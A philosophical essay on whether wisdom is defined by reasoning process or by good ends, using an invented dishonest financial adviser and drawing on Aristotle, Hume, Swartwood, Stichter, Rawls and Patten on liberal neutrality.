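# Procedural and substantive conceptions of wisdom and the search for a value-neutral core

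## What it means to define wisdom by process or by outcome

Wisdom, in everyday speech, is good judgment about hard questions of how to live and what to do. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, and psychologists have studied it with tests and interviews for about forty years. According to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?* (2026), researchers still don't agree on a definition. This is partly because they disagree about what makes a person wise. Some say it is how she thinks, such as whether she admits what she does not know or listens to people who see the matter differently. Others hold that a person who thinks well in the service of bad ends is not wise.

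In an invented example, an elderly widow who has inherited her husband's savings and has never managed money consults two financial advisers. Each knows how little he can predict about her health or the markets. Each considers her point of view and sees that she fears becoming a burden to her children more than being poor. Each thinks through several futures, including one in which she lives to a hundred and one in which she needs a nursing home next spring, and drops his standard plan when he sees that it does not fit her. The honest adviser does all this to serve her, while the dishonest one does it to empty her account. Because the dishonest adviser is humble about what he knows, he checks whether any relative reads her bank statements instead of assuming that none does. Because he understands her point of view, he knows that she would rather lose money than seem to distrust a polite man.

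On a procedural conception, wisdom is a way of reasoning, and anyone who reasons in that way is wise, whatever they conclude or pursue. A dishonest adviser who reasons this way is therefore as wise as an honest one. A substantive conception adds a requirement about ends, values or results, which the dishonest adviser does not meet.

Psychologists use both ways of defining wisdom. In *Wisdom in Context* (2017), the social scientist Igor Grossmann wrote that philosophers and psychologists were converging on certain aspects of thinking, such as intellectual humility and the recognition of uncertainty and change, that let people apply what they know to the challenges of life. Neither of those aspects concerns the thinker's goals. Sternberg and Glück, in *Wisdom*, instead define wisdom as the use of knowledge and skill toward a common good, which a person achieves by balancing her own interests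 against other people's and larger ones, over the short and long term, and through positive ethical values. They add that no one can be wise without such values. The bad leader they describe closely resembles the dishonest adviser, in that he listens to others to find out what he can gain from them.

Psychologists across the field are split between the procedural and substantive conceptions. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises seven psychological theories of wisdom in a table. As the table words them, four include ethical values, the common good or concern for others among the elements of wisdom, and three do not. Few psychologists hold a purely procedural conception, though. For example, the entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats control of one's own thought as central to wise reasoning, but also mentions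 ethical principles and a common good.

### Reasoning, aim and result

People often describe the contrast as one between process and outcome, but "outcome" is ambiguous. It can mean the aim a person has chosen, which others may or may not endorse, or what happens afterwards. A definition of wisdom therefore has to consider the reasoning, the aim and the result separately.

Luck can make an adviser's result differ from his aim. Suppose the honest adviser spreads the widow's money over sound investments, and an unforeseen crash destroys half of it. Or suppose the dishonest adviser sells her shares in a fund and moves the proceeds to his own account. A week later the fund collapses, and the police arrest him before he has spent anything. The widow recovers all the money and ends up richer than if she had never met him. The table shows who counts as wise in each case, assuming both men reason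 equally well.

| Case | Reasoning alone counts | Reasoning and aim count | Reasoning and result count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser, ordinary markets | wise | wise | wise |
| Honest adviser, crash | wise | wise | not wise |
| Dishonest adviser, theft succeeds | wise | not wise | not wise |
| Dishonest adviser, theft misfires | wise | not wise | wise |

Judging by results means condemning the honest adviser for a crash and commending a thief because his crime went wrong. That is hard to accept, and several philosophers have backed away from it. In *Wisdom*, Whitcomb (2011) discusses two definitions by the philosopher Sharon Ryan. In the first, a wise person is a free agent who knows how to live well, does live well, and does so because of that knowledge. The second keeps only the knowledge from this list. Whitcomb thinks Ryan had good reason to drop the rest, since constant bad luck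 could turn every wise choice a person makes into a tragedy without making the person less wise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) describes a recent theory, by Cheng-hung Tsai, on which wisdom still depends on outcome, because the wise person must succeed at living well. The Stoics also required success, but they thought it did not depend on luck. They held that only virtue mattered, so their sage lived well even under torture. A more moderate position in the same survey requires only that the wise person be committed or disposed to living well, whether or not she succeeds.

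In practice, it is easy to confuse wise reasoning with good outcomes. Sternberg and Glück recognize this danger when they write that, if another accident like Chernobyl happens, people will look back on advocates of nuclear power as tremendously unwise, even if those advocates had carefully compared the likely deaths from an accident with the likely deaths from climate change. Yet in the same chapter they treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a remarkably accurate test of which leaders were wise, with the spread of the virus as the evidence. The number of cases depended on a leader's reasoning, such as whether he listened to experts, and on his aims, such as whose interests he put first, but also on a good deal of luck.

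The harder dispute is over whether a wise person must aim at living well. Ryan's second definition required the wise person to appreciate the true value of living well, and Whitcomb rejects even that. He imagines a sage whose medicine makes him so depressed that he no longer wants a good life for himself. The sage keeps all his knowledge and can still give visitors good advice, so Whitcomb sees no reason to say that the drug has destroyed his wisdom. Whitcomb also describes Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul, as "wise but evil", since he knows which advice will ruin Faust and so presumably knows which advice would help.

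For Whitcomb, practical wisdom is knowledge of how to live well, which includes knowing which ends are worth having. Someone who can get whatever he wants but doesn't know what is worth wanting lacks it. The dishonest adviser could therefore be practically wise, but only if he knows what a good life is and ignores that knowledge. Whitcomb's view doesn't fit neatly into either the procedural or the substantive conception, since it requires a wise person to know the good but not to pursue it.

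The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against him that there is something deeply irrational about knowing how to live well and refusing to try, and that such a wicked person is better described as clever. The psychologist Michel Ferrari goes further in a symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari (2026). He argues that calling a person or a decision wise marks it as worthy of admiration and aspiration, so wisdom necessarily combines fact and value. If he is right, "a wise swindle" is close to a contradiction, and a psychologist who measures only reasoning is measuring something real but mislabeling it as wisdom.

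Much of this depends on how people use the word "wisdom", which researchers can agree to change, but they cannot settle by agreement whether good reasoning and good aims tend to occur together. Whitcomb suspects that they do. He finds very few characters in literature, film or life who are both wise and wicked. He thinks this is because someone who knows how to live well will probably do so, much as someone who knows how to walk well will seldom choose to walk badly. He allows for exceptions, though, and the dishonest adviser could be one of them.

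### What metacognition is

Procedural definitions of wisdom focus mostly on metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. For example, a reader monitors her thinking when she notices that she has taken in nothing from a page, and regulates it when she decides to reread the page.

In the 2026 journal version of *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues place metacognition one level above ordinary problem solving. The lower level consists of what they call object-level strategies, which are rules of thumb, stories and calculations that can each provide an answer. These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost." People use metacognitive strategies to seek out the information a rule requires, choose between conflicting rules, and check that the answer is not absurd.

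Their example is a world-class cardiologist who realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She could trust her own judgment or someone better informed. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits how far his expertise applies, and then adopts his view. Her knowledge of hearts is object-level, while her recognition that it is not enough in this case is metacognitive.

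Much metacognition has little to do with wisdom. Double-checking a sum, for example, involves monitoring one's own thinking, but the sum has a right answer. Johnson and colleagues reserve the term "perspectival metacognition" for the skills that help with problems where viewpoints conflict and nobody can simply mark one correct. These include humility about one's own knowledge, seeking out and balancing other perspectives, and adapting to the context.

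Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, note that the common wisdom model, a consensus definition from 2020, limits perspectival metacognition to thinking about one's own thoughts. They fault the model for leaving out theory of mind, the separate ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels. The dishonest adviser uses theory of mind to infer that the widow is lonely, and metacognition to recognize that this is a guess he should test before acting on it.

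Neither ability requires the dishonest adviser to care about the widow. He may know quite precisely what she will feel when she finds the account empty, but he does not mind. The sociologist Monika Ardelt has a related complaint, reported in Knowable Magazine, that Grossmann's definition leaves out emotional skills. Ardelt's own questionnaire for measuring wisdom includes compassion.

### Why a neutral definition is attractive

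Given that it lets in the dishonest adviser, a purely procedural definition needs something to recommend it. Its main attraction is that it looks value-neutral, meaning that it does not presuppose one contested view of what is good. (Neutrality has several senses, which political philosophers have worked hard to separate.)

Defining wisdom by process lets scientists measure it without moralizing. Grossmann's team assesses wise reasoning with a scale that covers intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, consideration of several viewpoints and the search for compromise. A researcher can use it on a devout Catholic and an atheist who are quarrelling over a relative's divorce without deciding whether the divorce is right. To score them by their contribution to the common good, she would first have to know what that is. Sternberg and Glück admit that no one can tell us this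 and that working it out is a large part of wisdom. They also warn that people confuse the interests of their own "tribe" with the good of everyone, citing examples from the medieval Crusaders to Western troops in Vietnam. Psychologists who score answers could make the same mistake, since they belong to tribes too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher Jason Swartwood holds that wisdom is a normative ideal, a standard for how people ought to decide, and that empirical research alone cannot give an adequate account of such an ideal. On this view, a psychologist who measures humility accurately may still not have measured wisdom.

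Designers of AI have a similar motive, but their problem is more pressing because their systems serve people who disagree about religion, politics and other matters. Anyone who builds values into such a system has to choose whose values to use. Johnson and colleagues propose to give AI the right strategies for reasoning "rather than the 'right' values", partly because they fear that today's values would otherwise become fixed and stall social progress. They also concede that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and they leave open whether someone could use a wise AI for malicious ends.

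One reply to that worry is that good reasoners will look after other people anyway, out of self-interest. Johnson and colleagues suggest that putting the common good first may often be the most effective policy even for a self-interested person, for example when the same partners meet repeatedly or when third parties care about a person's reputation. That may well be true in much of ordinary life, but it doesn't protect the widow, since the dishonest adviser intends to deal with her only once and chose her because nobody was watching.

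A core of wisdom that everyone could accept may therefore require too little to exclude the dishonest adviser, and adding a requirement that excludes him may mean the core is no longer value-neutral.

There are two ways to exclude the dishonest adviser, and neither is obviously hopeless. The first is to argue that his reasoning is flawed. Wise reasoners balance viewpoints, and he gives the widow's interests no weight, though he understands them perfectly. This argument works only if balancing means that her interests must count for something in the decision, and not just that he takes them into account when he plans. But then the list of reasoning skills already included a moral demand.

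The other solution is to add a moral requirement so modest that hardly anyone would dispute it. Sternberg and Glück think that almost any culture would share values such as compassion, fairness and honesty, at least at the most general level, and honesty alone is enough to rule out the theft. But these values don't determine what serving the widow would mean. Suppose she wants to give most of her savings to her church and live on very little. Two honest and compassionate advisers might respond differently, one carrying out her wish and the other talking her out of it. A definition of wisdom that counts only one of them as wise depends on a particular view of what is good for her.

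## Does wisdom judge ends or only means? Aristotle, Hume and their successors

If wanting to rob a widow were a mistake in reasoning, like a wrong sum, a procedural definition of wisdom would exclude the dishonest adviser without any added requirement about values. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether reasoning can work out what is worth wanting (philosophers call this judging ends) or only how to get what a person already wants (finding means).

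### Practical wisdom and cleverness

Most philosophical accounts of practical wisdom start from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, and some psychologists now base measurable models on his account. A person with practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, deliberates well about what makes for a good life in general, not only about health or strength. Aristotle distinguished it from cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but if the goal is bad it is, in W. D. Ross's translation, "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires cleverness, since someone who means well but cannot work out how to do good is not wise. But Aristotle concluded that nobody can be practically wise without also being good.

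Aristotle argued that practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and that if this premise is false, someone can reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong conclusion. He thought that only a good person sees the premise correctly, because vice deceives people about what is worth pursuing. Pleasure and pain, he wrote, distort a person's judgment about what to do, but not about the angles of a triangle. Greed could therefore lead the dishonest adviser to believe that the widow's money matters more than her trust, without affecting his arithmetic.

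Aristotle discusses a man much like this adviser, a clever but bad man who gets what he set out to get. In one sense the man has deliberated correctly, "but he will have got for himself a great evil". Good deliberation in the full sense has to reach something good and reach it properly, so someone who arrives at the right act through false reasoning has not deliberated well either.

Aristotle also separates wisdom from skill. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose, to let a pupil hear it, is better than one who cannot help it. Aristotle holds that this is true of the arts generally, but that in practical wisdom erring willingly is worse than erring by accident. The dishonest adviser errs willingly, so his power to ruin a client whenever he likes may show that he is good at finance, but not that he is wise.

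Practical wisdom needs virtue, then, but Aristotle thought that virtue also needs practical wisdom. Children and animals can be brave by nature, but without reason their bravery does harm, just as a strong body without sight falls heavily. This mutual dependence seems to mean that nobody could acquire either one first. Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, describe a course of development that suggests how people could acquire both. Upbringing gives children a rough concern for honesty and kindness, which experience and reflection slowly refine into an understanding of when and how to be honest and kind.

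### Deliberating about ends

But Aristotle also wrote that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes his end for granted and works backwards from it to something he can do now. Aristotle later adds that virtue makes people aim at the right mark, while practical wisdom makes them take the right means. If so, practical wisdom does not judge ends at all and is only cleverness in a good person. Yet he also credits the statesman Pericles with practical wisdom for seeing what is good for men in general, and describes practical wisdom as the "true apprehension" of an end.

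Jessica Moss, in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011), takes the remarks about virtue and means at face value. On her reading, character, meaning the non-rational part of the soul as trained by habit, sets a person's ends, and practical wisdom considers only how to pursue them. Whether a man finds honest dealing or easy money attractive depends on his upbringing, not his reasoning. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, defends the more traditional view that Aristotle gave reason a part in discerning which ends are good. If Moss is right, the difference between a wise person and the dishonest adviser starts in their characters, so a test that examined only how they reason about means could not tell them apart.

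David Wiggins, in a paper of 1975–76, gave reason a larger role. He and several other scholars with similar readings point out that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" literally refers to things "toward" an end, and they include among these the question of what the end consists in. On their reading, living well is too vague to pursue as it stands. Friendship, health and virtue are parts of it and not just means to it, so people who deliberate about what place to give each of them are deliberating about the end itself. Cammack (2013) criticises these readings in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*.

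An invented case shows the difference. A hospital offers a nurse the job of running its emergency department. She has wanted it for years, but she would get home after eight most evenings, and her son is nine. She can treat this as a problem about means. She wants to take the job and have her son looked after, so she compares a childminder, an after-school club and her father, who lives nearby but often falls asleep in the afternoon. One of these will work best, and within a month or so she will know whether she picked it.

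She may find, though, that she is not sure what she meant by looking after him. If she meant that he should be safe and fed and with someone who likes him, her father and an alarm clock might do. If she meant that she should be there when he talks about his day, which he does only at bedtime, then no childminder is a means to that. When she decides between these, her end is still to be a good mother, but she knows better what that involves. She has to check her answer against other things she cares about, what she remembers of her own childhood, and what the boy says when she asks him. She cannot check it by trying it for a month and counting the missed meals. The job raises the same question, since it could be a way to pay the rent or part of what makes her life a good one.

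Cammack doubts that Aristotle would have called this deliberation. She argues that if deliberating about things "toward" an end includes deciding what the end is, his distinction between ends and the things toward them disappears, though he repeats it several times. He also insists that deliberation has to stop somewhere. When he describes his own inquiry into happiness, he uses verbs for considering, examining and defining, never the verb for deliberating. Cammack argues that he reserves "deliberation" for weighing options in one's power. Ends come from human nature, which for Aristotle includes language and political life, so they are not in anyone's power, though people can still reason about them in other ways.

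Cammack's evidence about the vocabulary is strong, but it matters less for a theory of wisdom than for Aristotle scholarship. She and Wiggins can agree that the nurse is using reason to work out what her end involves, whatever the right Greek verb for it is.

None of these readings makes the dishonest adviser wise, since Aristotle excludes bad men outright. But the ability to specify ends would not reform him. He too has a vague wish to live well, and he can specify it as retirement to a house by the sea. Aristotle would answer that this only appears good to him, just as things taste different to a sick man and a healthy one, and that the good man is the "norm and measure" in such matters. That is a substantive standard, and anyone applying it must first identify the good man. The adviser would probably choose someone who shares his ends.

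### Hume on reason and desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) denied that reason could correct anyone's ultimate ends. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote (quoted in Cammack). By passions he meant desires and feelings of all kinds. We use reason to find out what is true, but a truth moves us to act only if we already want something. Someone who wants to eat a mushroom will stop wanting it when they learn it is poisonous, but only because they would rather live. No fact about mushrooms, or about anything else, would show that they are correct to want to live. Hume accepted this conclusion, and said that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

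On Hume's view, the dishonest adviser has made no error of reasoning unless he has his facts wrong. Hume traced moral judgment to feelings such as sympathy, which most people share, so he could still condemn the adviser. Wisdom would then have to be either skill in finding means, which the adviser has, or that skill together with the right feelings, which he lacks. On the second account, part of wisdom comes from something other than reason.

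This brings Hume close to Moss's Aristotle, since both trace ends to feeling. According to Cammack, scholars adopted the wider reading of deliberation partly to distance Aristotle from Hume and most modern economists. Even if Moss is right, the two still differ, because Aristotle thought that a person with a well-trained character desires what really is good, whereas Hume did not think that a passion could be true or false.

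Hume also argued that no set of statements about how things are implies a statement about how they ought to be, a point Swartwood and Tiberius apply to wisdom. For example, the fact that driving drunk puts people at greater risk of injury implies that one ought not to do it only if we add that people ought not to create such risks. For this reason, Swartwood holds that empirical research alone cannot give an account of wisdom. To call a way of reasoning wise, a psychologist also needs a premise about what is worth aspiring to.

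The claim that "ought" does not follow from "is" is weaker than the claim about passions, though people sometimes confuse the two. Swartwood and Tiberius accept it and still think that people can reason well or badly about what they ought to do. They give an example when they discuss the theory that each culture decides what counts as wise. If the theory were true, a society that approved of slavery would be right about what wisdom is, and its critics would have no standard to appeal to. Most people cannot accept that, so they have a reason to give up the theory. This is reasoning about values, but it works by testing some of a person's convictions against others, so it needs convictions to start from.

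### Modern definitions of practical wisdom

Most philosophers who write about wisdom today think that a wise person must know something about how to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Kekes (1983), who says the wise man knows how to build a pattern that is likely to lead to a good life, given the human situation. It also quotes Robert Nozick's (1989) long list of things a wise person understands, including the most important goals in life, how to reach them without giving up too much, what dangers threaten them, what different kinds of people are like, which limitations nobody can avoid, one's own real motives, and the "true and unapparent value" of things.

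The dishonest adviser would do well on much of Nozick's list, because he knows what lonely people are like, what is feasible, and which dangers threaten his plan. He probably does badly on the most important goals and the true value of things. If he does know that the widow's trust is worth more than her money, he still fails by taking the money, at least on the view, which the encyclopedia attributes to Nozick and Kekes, that a wise person's actions must match their understanding. Kekes wrote that wisdom "ought also to show in the man who has it". Both judgments against the adviser assume that her money is not what matters, but neither Kekes's formula nor Nozick's list establishes this. Nozick left open whether life has an ultimate goal.

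Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, defines practical wisdom as a grasp of how one ought to conduct oneself, all things considered, in particular situations. He imagines a student whose friend has handed in an essay bought on the internet. Knowing how to avoid making the friend angry does not make the student wise. She would also have to weigh fairness, her own well-being and whether she can help the friend become a better person. The dishonest adviser has answered a similarly narrow question, about how to get the money without anyone noticing. But he could reply that he has considered everything else too, and that the money outweighed it.

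Swartwood has also argued that wisdom is the same kind of understanding as expert skill in fields such as firefighting. An experienced firefighter recognises what sort of fire she is facing and decides whether to rescue a man on the stairs first or stop the flames from spreading. She does much of this by intuition built up through practice. The comparison is attractive because psychologists can study firefighters without first settling what a good life is. But firefighters can see whether their decisions worked. Swartwood concedes that nobody gets feedback on how to live just by watching what happens, and he thinks it has to come partly from reflection.

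Swartwood makes a related objection to psychologists who score only how people reason. Two people deciding about an abortion might show the same humility, consider the same perspectives and look equally hard for a compromise, but reach opposite conclusions. Swartwood thinks their shared strategies do not show that they are equally wise. That seems correct, but a researcher would need a view about abortion to say which of them is wiser, and defining wisdom by process was supposed to make such a view unnecessary. Opposite conclusions also do not always mean that someone has made a mistake. Swartwood allows that a situation can have several equally good responses, as when an introvert and an extrovert console the same friend in different ways.

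Whether the adviser has the skill depends on what counts as success. If success means achieving whatever one is trying to do, he is an expert. For Swartwood, success means living as one ought, so an adviser who robs his clients is failing, however smoothly he does it. This answers Aristotle's point about the pianist, but it does so by putting the moral requirement into the definition of success.

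Julia Annas doubts that a bad person could even fake this kind of skill. As Swartwood and Tiberius report her argument, a moral theory that worked like a computer manual would let a clever teenager with no experience of life act rightly every time, and let a vicious adviser give reliably good guidance. She finds both implausible, so she doubts that anyone could write such a manual. Whitcomb's Mephistopheles, who knows what advice would help Faust, would be a counterexample if he could exist. In the widow's case, both Annas and Whitcomb may have a point. The dishonest adviser surely knows which investments are safe and could tell her, but it is much less clear that he could advise her well on whether to give most of her savings to her church.

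Matt Stichter (2020) argues in a conference paper, *Critical Reflection on a Flourishing Life*, that Swartwood has described skill and left out wisdom. He distinguishes setting goals from striving for them. A firefighter who decides to save the man before the building is still striving, since she is balancing goals that her job has already given her. She is not asking whether firefighters need to save lives, or whether she wants to be a firefighter. Stichter reserves "wisdom" for questions like these, which people face when they choose a goal and again when they look back on the results. He makes a similar complaint about Stephen Grimm's definition of wisdom, which requires knowledge of what is good for well-being, of where one stands in relation to it and of a strategy for getting it. Stichter replies that a thermostat also has a goal, a way of checking the temperature and a way of changing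 it. Since thermostats are not wise, he concludes that Grimm's three conditions do not isolate what wisdom adds.

For Stichter, wisdom adds an examination of one's inherited idea of a flourishing life. People absorb this idea from parents, religion, friends and society before they are old enough to reflect on it. Someone who lived up to it perfectly could still exemplify a corrupt morality. The dishonest adviser may have learned his trade in an office where everyone joked about cheating old women, and lived by that office's idea of success ever since. Stichter would not call him wise, because he has never asked whether that idea is good.

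But the adviser might ask, and decide that it is. Stichter has an answer, since he requires "apt" value judgments and justified standards, not just any reflection. Without the word "apt", the adviser would count as wise if he had thought the matter over and approved of himself. Stichter does not assume a single correct idea of flourishing, but he thinks reflection can separate better ideas from worse ones. He leaves open which skills this takes, and admits that people may wait a long time to learn whether a change of priorities was an improvement.

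### Coherence and the coherent villain

A middle position between Hume and Aristotle holds that people can criticise ends without having a list of good ones. They do it by testing a person's ends against each other and against what she would endorse if she thought honestly about them. The clearest version is Tiberius's account of what she calls reflective wisdom, the wisdom a person needs to live a life that is good from her own point of view. According to Swartwood and Tiberius, it takes enough self-knowledge to see what matters to her and what stands in the way, emotions that respond to that knowledge, and the ability to shift attention between values as the situation requires.

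This leaves a lot to reflect on. If the nurse takes the job and still says that her son comes first, although she has not put him to bed since March, she has to change either her hours or what she says. She might realize that she wanted the promotion mainly because her sister had one, and then stop wanting it. Nobody has to tell her how much a career is worth compared with a child. Hume could accept these criticisms because each draws on something she already cares about. This way of judging ends comes closest to being neutral between values.

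It would also rule out many dishonest advisers. A man who steals from his clients often wants his children to respect him, hides the accounts from his wife, and tells himself that his clients will never miss the money. If he reflected steadily on all this, he could not endorse it, and his own values would give him reason to stop.

But a villain can be coherent. The adviser might have no family to deceive and no desire for anyone's respect. He might despise old people who are careless with money, and approve of his life after thinking about it honestly and at length. Swartwood gives the examples of a vindictive autocrat and a serial killer, who are not virtuous just because they live up to their own "warped commitments". He takes this to show why Aristotle needed to separate wisdom from cleverness. These examples need not refute Tiberius, whose reflective wisdom concerns a life that is good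 from the person's own point of view, but they do show that such wisdom is not enough to exclude the dishonest adviser.

Defenders of the middle position might reply that coherent villains hardly exist, much as Whitcomb suspects that few people are both wise and wicked. Even if they are right, the definition would still be flawed, because it would count any coherent villain who did exist as wise.

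A better reply comes from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who thought that people become good by extending feelings they already have. As Swartwood explains, even very hard-hearted people sometimes feel concern for someone, and they can ask whether other cases are similar in the ways that matter. If the adviser is fond of his own mother, someone can ask him how she differs from the widow. He will say that the widow is not his mother. Most people think this is a good reason to visit his mother but no reason to rob someone else's. They are surely right, but the adviser can disagree with them without contradicting himself.

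## Neutrality between ways of life in liberal political philosophy since 1971

If no argument is sure to persuade a coherent person who wants the wrong things, people who have to live together need some other way to agree. A devout Catholic and an atheist may never agree on whether divorce is wrong, but they live under the same divorce law and pay taxes for the same schools. Liberal political philosophers have worked for decades on a version of this problem, asking whether a state could act on principles that both could accept without giving up their own ideas of how to live.

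Many liberal philosophers argued that the state should stay neutral between "conceptions of the good", meaning people's views of what makes a life worth living. They saw this as an extension of religious tolerance, as Richard Arneson explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003). On this view, a state that takes no side between religions should also take no side between a life of scholarship and a life of surfing.

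### Rawls's thin theory of the good

The most influential attempt is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society in an imaginary "original position", where they did not know their own place in that society, including their wealth, their religion and even their aims in life. Their ignorance keeps the choice fair, since nobody can rig the principles in her own favour. But someone who does not know whether she will be a nun or a property developer seems to have no reason to prefer one set of principles to another.

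Rawls gave the person choosing principles of justice a basis for her choice in what he called the thin theory of the good, which he restricted to "the bare essentials". On this account, rational people want certain things whatever their plans are, because they need them to carry those plans out. These primary goods include liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and self-respect, which Rawls thought was perhaps the most important. The chooser can prefer more of them to less without knowing what she will use them for. Rawls argued that she would choose equal basic liberties for everyone and fair opportunity, and would allow inequalities of wealth only where they benefit the worst off. A state can also use primary goods to identify the worst off, because it can compare people's incomes and liberties without judging whose life is better.

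Rawls first uses the thin theory to reach principles of justice. He then uses those principles to build a "full theory", which covers what makes someone a good person and which plans of life are acceptable. Starting with the full theory would have made the argument circular.

Rawls's thin theory defines a good thing of any kind as one with the properties that it is rational to want in such a thing, given what people use it for. By this definition someone can be a good assassin, and saying so implies no approval of assassination. Rawls was content with this. He did not expect the thin theory to distinguish good people from bad ones, because he did not think that rationality alone could yield an account of what is right. The dishonest adviser is a good swindler in the same sense. A good judge is different, since the job itself requires a desire to decide cases fairly. A procedural definition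 of wisdom treats "wise" like "good assassin", while a substantive definition treats it more like "good judge".

### Neutral in aim, justification or effect

Ronald Dworkin gave neutrality its best-known statement in *Liberalism* (1978). He held that political decisions must be, as far as possible, "independent of any particular conception of the good life". But a decision can be independent of such a conception in several ways, and Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) sets them out as separate tests.

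A policy violates neutrality of aim if the state adopts it to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if the state's basic reason for it includes a judgment about how valuable such a conception is. It violates neutrality of effect if it makes one conception more or less successful than its rivals, compared with some suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this. In Patten's sense, a conception is more successful when more people adopt it or it becomes easier to live by.

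These tests can give different results for the same policy. Suppose a government pays a church to recruit members because officials believe that churchgoers riot less. The government's basic reason is public order, which implies nothing about whether the religion is true or good, so the policy is neutral in justification. But the policy is not neutral in aim, because the government is trying to make one religion grow.

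Patten gives the example of a government that makes the majority's church official so that its members will trust the state more. The legislators have no opinion about the religion and don't mind whether it grows. On his account this policy is neutral in both aim and justification, although many people would regard it as obviously taking sides. Neutrality of effect rules it out, but also rules out almost everything else. For example, when people may choose their religion freely, dull churches lose members to lively ones, and liberals do not think the state owes the dull churches compensation.

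Patten therefore proposes a further test, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival conceptions equally. His example is a town that opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. The softball players soon organize games, but there are too few cricketers for a match. The effects are unequal, but the town has treated both groups alike. Neutrality of treatment is the only one of the tests that distinguishes the official church from freedom of religion.

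| Policy | Aim | Justification | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a church to recruit, to prevent riots | not neutral | neutral | not neutral | not neutral |
| Make the majority's church official, to win trust | neutral | neutral | not neutral | not neutral |
| Let everyone choose a religion | neutral | neutral | not neutral | neutral |

### Do primary goods suit every way of life?

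Primary goods are more useful for some plans than for others, although they look neutral because they are useful for almost any plan. Patten recounts Thomas Nagel's 1973 objection that the original position already assumed an individualistic ideal, on which the best anyone can hope for is to follow his own path without interference, provided he respects the rights of others. Adina Schwartz gave the example of a socialist, who could not accept a society built on a preference for more wealth.

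One reply is that people can leave the goods they do not need. The widow who wants to live on very little loses nothing from a larger income and can give more of it to her church. The reply is weaker for people whose way of life depends on their neighbours. A villager may think a good life includes one day a week when every shop is shut and nobody works. If the law lets shopkeepers open whenever they like, she can still keep the Sabbath, but she loses the shared day of rest, and no increase in her own liberty or income will restore it.

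In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) called it a misunderstanding to see his view as arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism. He claimed neutrality of aim for his principles but not neutrality of effect. The law on shops may well be neutral in aim, but the villager is right that it makes her way of life harder. Her complaint does not contradict Rawls, though she may reasonably ask why the aim should matter more to her than the effect.

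### Overlapping consensus

Rawls himself later saw a different fault in his first book. It described a just society as one in which everyone accepted the same liberal philosophy, and he concluded that free people would never all do so. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that free institutions allow disagreement about the good to persist and perhaps grow, so only an oppressive state could keep everyone to one doctrine. The argument applies to liberal doctrines as well as religious ones, because Immanuel Kant's ideal of autonomy and John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality are also views about how to live, and many citizens do not hold them.

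Rawls's solution was for citizens to agree only on a "political conception of justice", a set of moral principles for society's main institutions and not for the rest of life. They would build it from ideas already familiar in a democracy, and each would support it for reasons drawn from her own religion or philosophy. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks God wants people to come to faith freely, and an atheist might support it because he thinks no church has authority over him. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

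Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that holds only while it suits each side's interests. If a Catholic and an atheist tolerate each other only because neither can win, their tolerance may end as soon as one side has a large enough majority. In an overlapping consensus, both have moral reasons to continue tolerating each other.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded 2005), Rawls limited the consensus to "reasonable" doctrines, which accept the essentials of a constitutional democracy. Reasonable people, in his account, offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, even when they would gain by breaking them. They also accept what he called the burdens of judgment, the fact that evidence and values are hard to weigh, so that careful and honest people reach different conclusions. He expected dictators and religious fundamentalists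 to reject all this, and wrote that "nothing more need be said" about their doctrines than that they are politically unreasonable.

Rawls gets agreement partly by excluding those who disagree, as a critic could point out, but the agreement is still worth something because many conflicting faiths and philosophies can join it. The dishonest adviser does not fit Rawls's description of reasonable people, because he breaks fair terms whenever doing so benefits him. He could still sincerely accept the burdens of judgment, which is close to the humility that procedural definitions of wisdom require. Rawls listed fairness as a separate requirement and did not try to derive it from humility.

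### The values behind neutrality

A state needs a reason to be neutral, and that reason may itself be a contested value. One common argument for neutrality is that a life is good only if the person living it has chosen it freely. *Liberal Neutrality Conference*, a report on the blog Crooked Timber, includes the objection that this is a controversial view of the good life. Parents who arrange their daughter's marriage, for example, may not share it.

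Charles Larmore bases neutrality on respect instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out his argument. People can think and act for reasons, and respecting them means engaging that ability. The principles a state imposes on someone should therefore be "as justifiable to that person as they are to us". Since citizens disagree about the good, they can justify principles to each other only by setting aside their controversial views and arguing from common ground. Larmore thus answers the charge of hidden values by accepting that neutrality rests on a moral commitment, but one about how to treat people who disagree rather than how to live.

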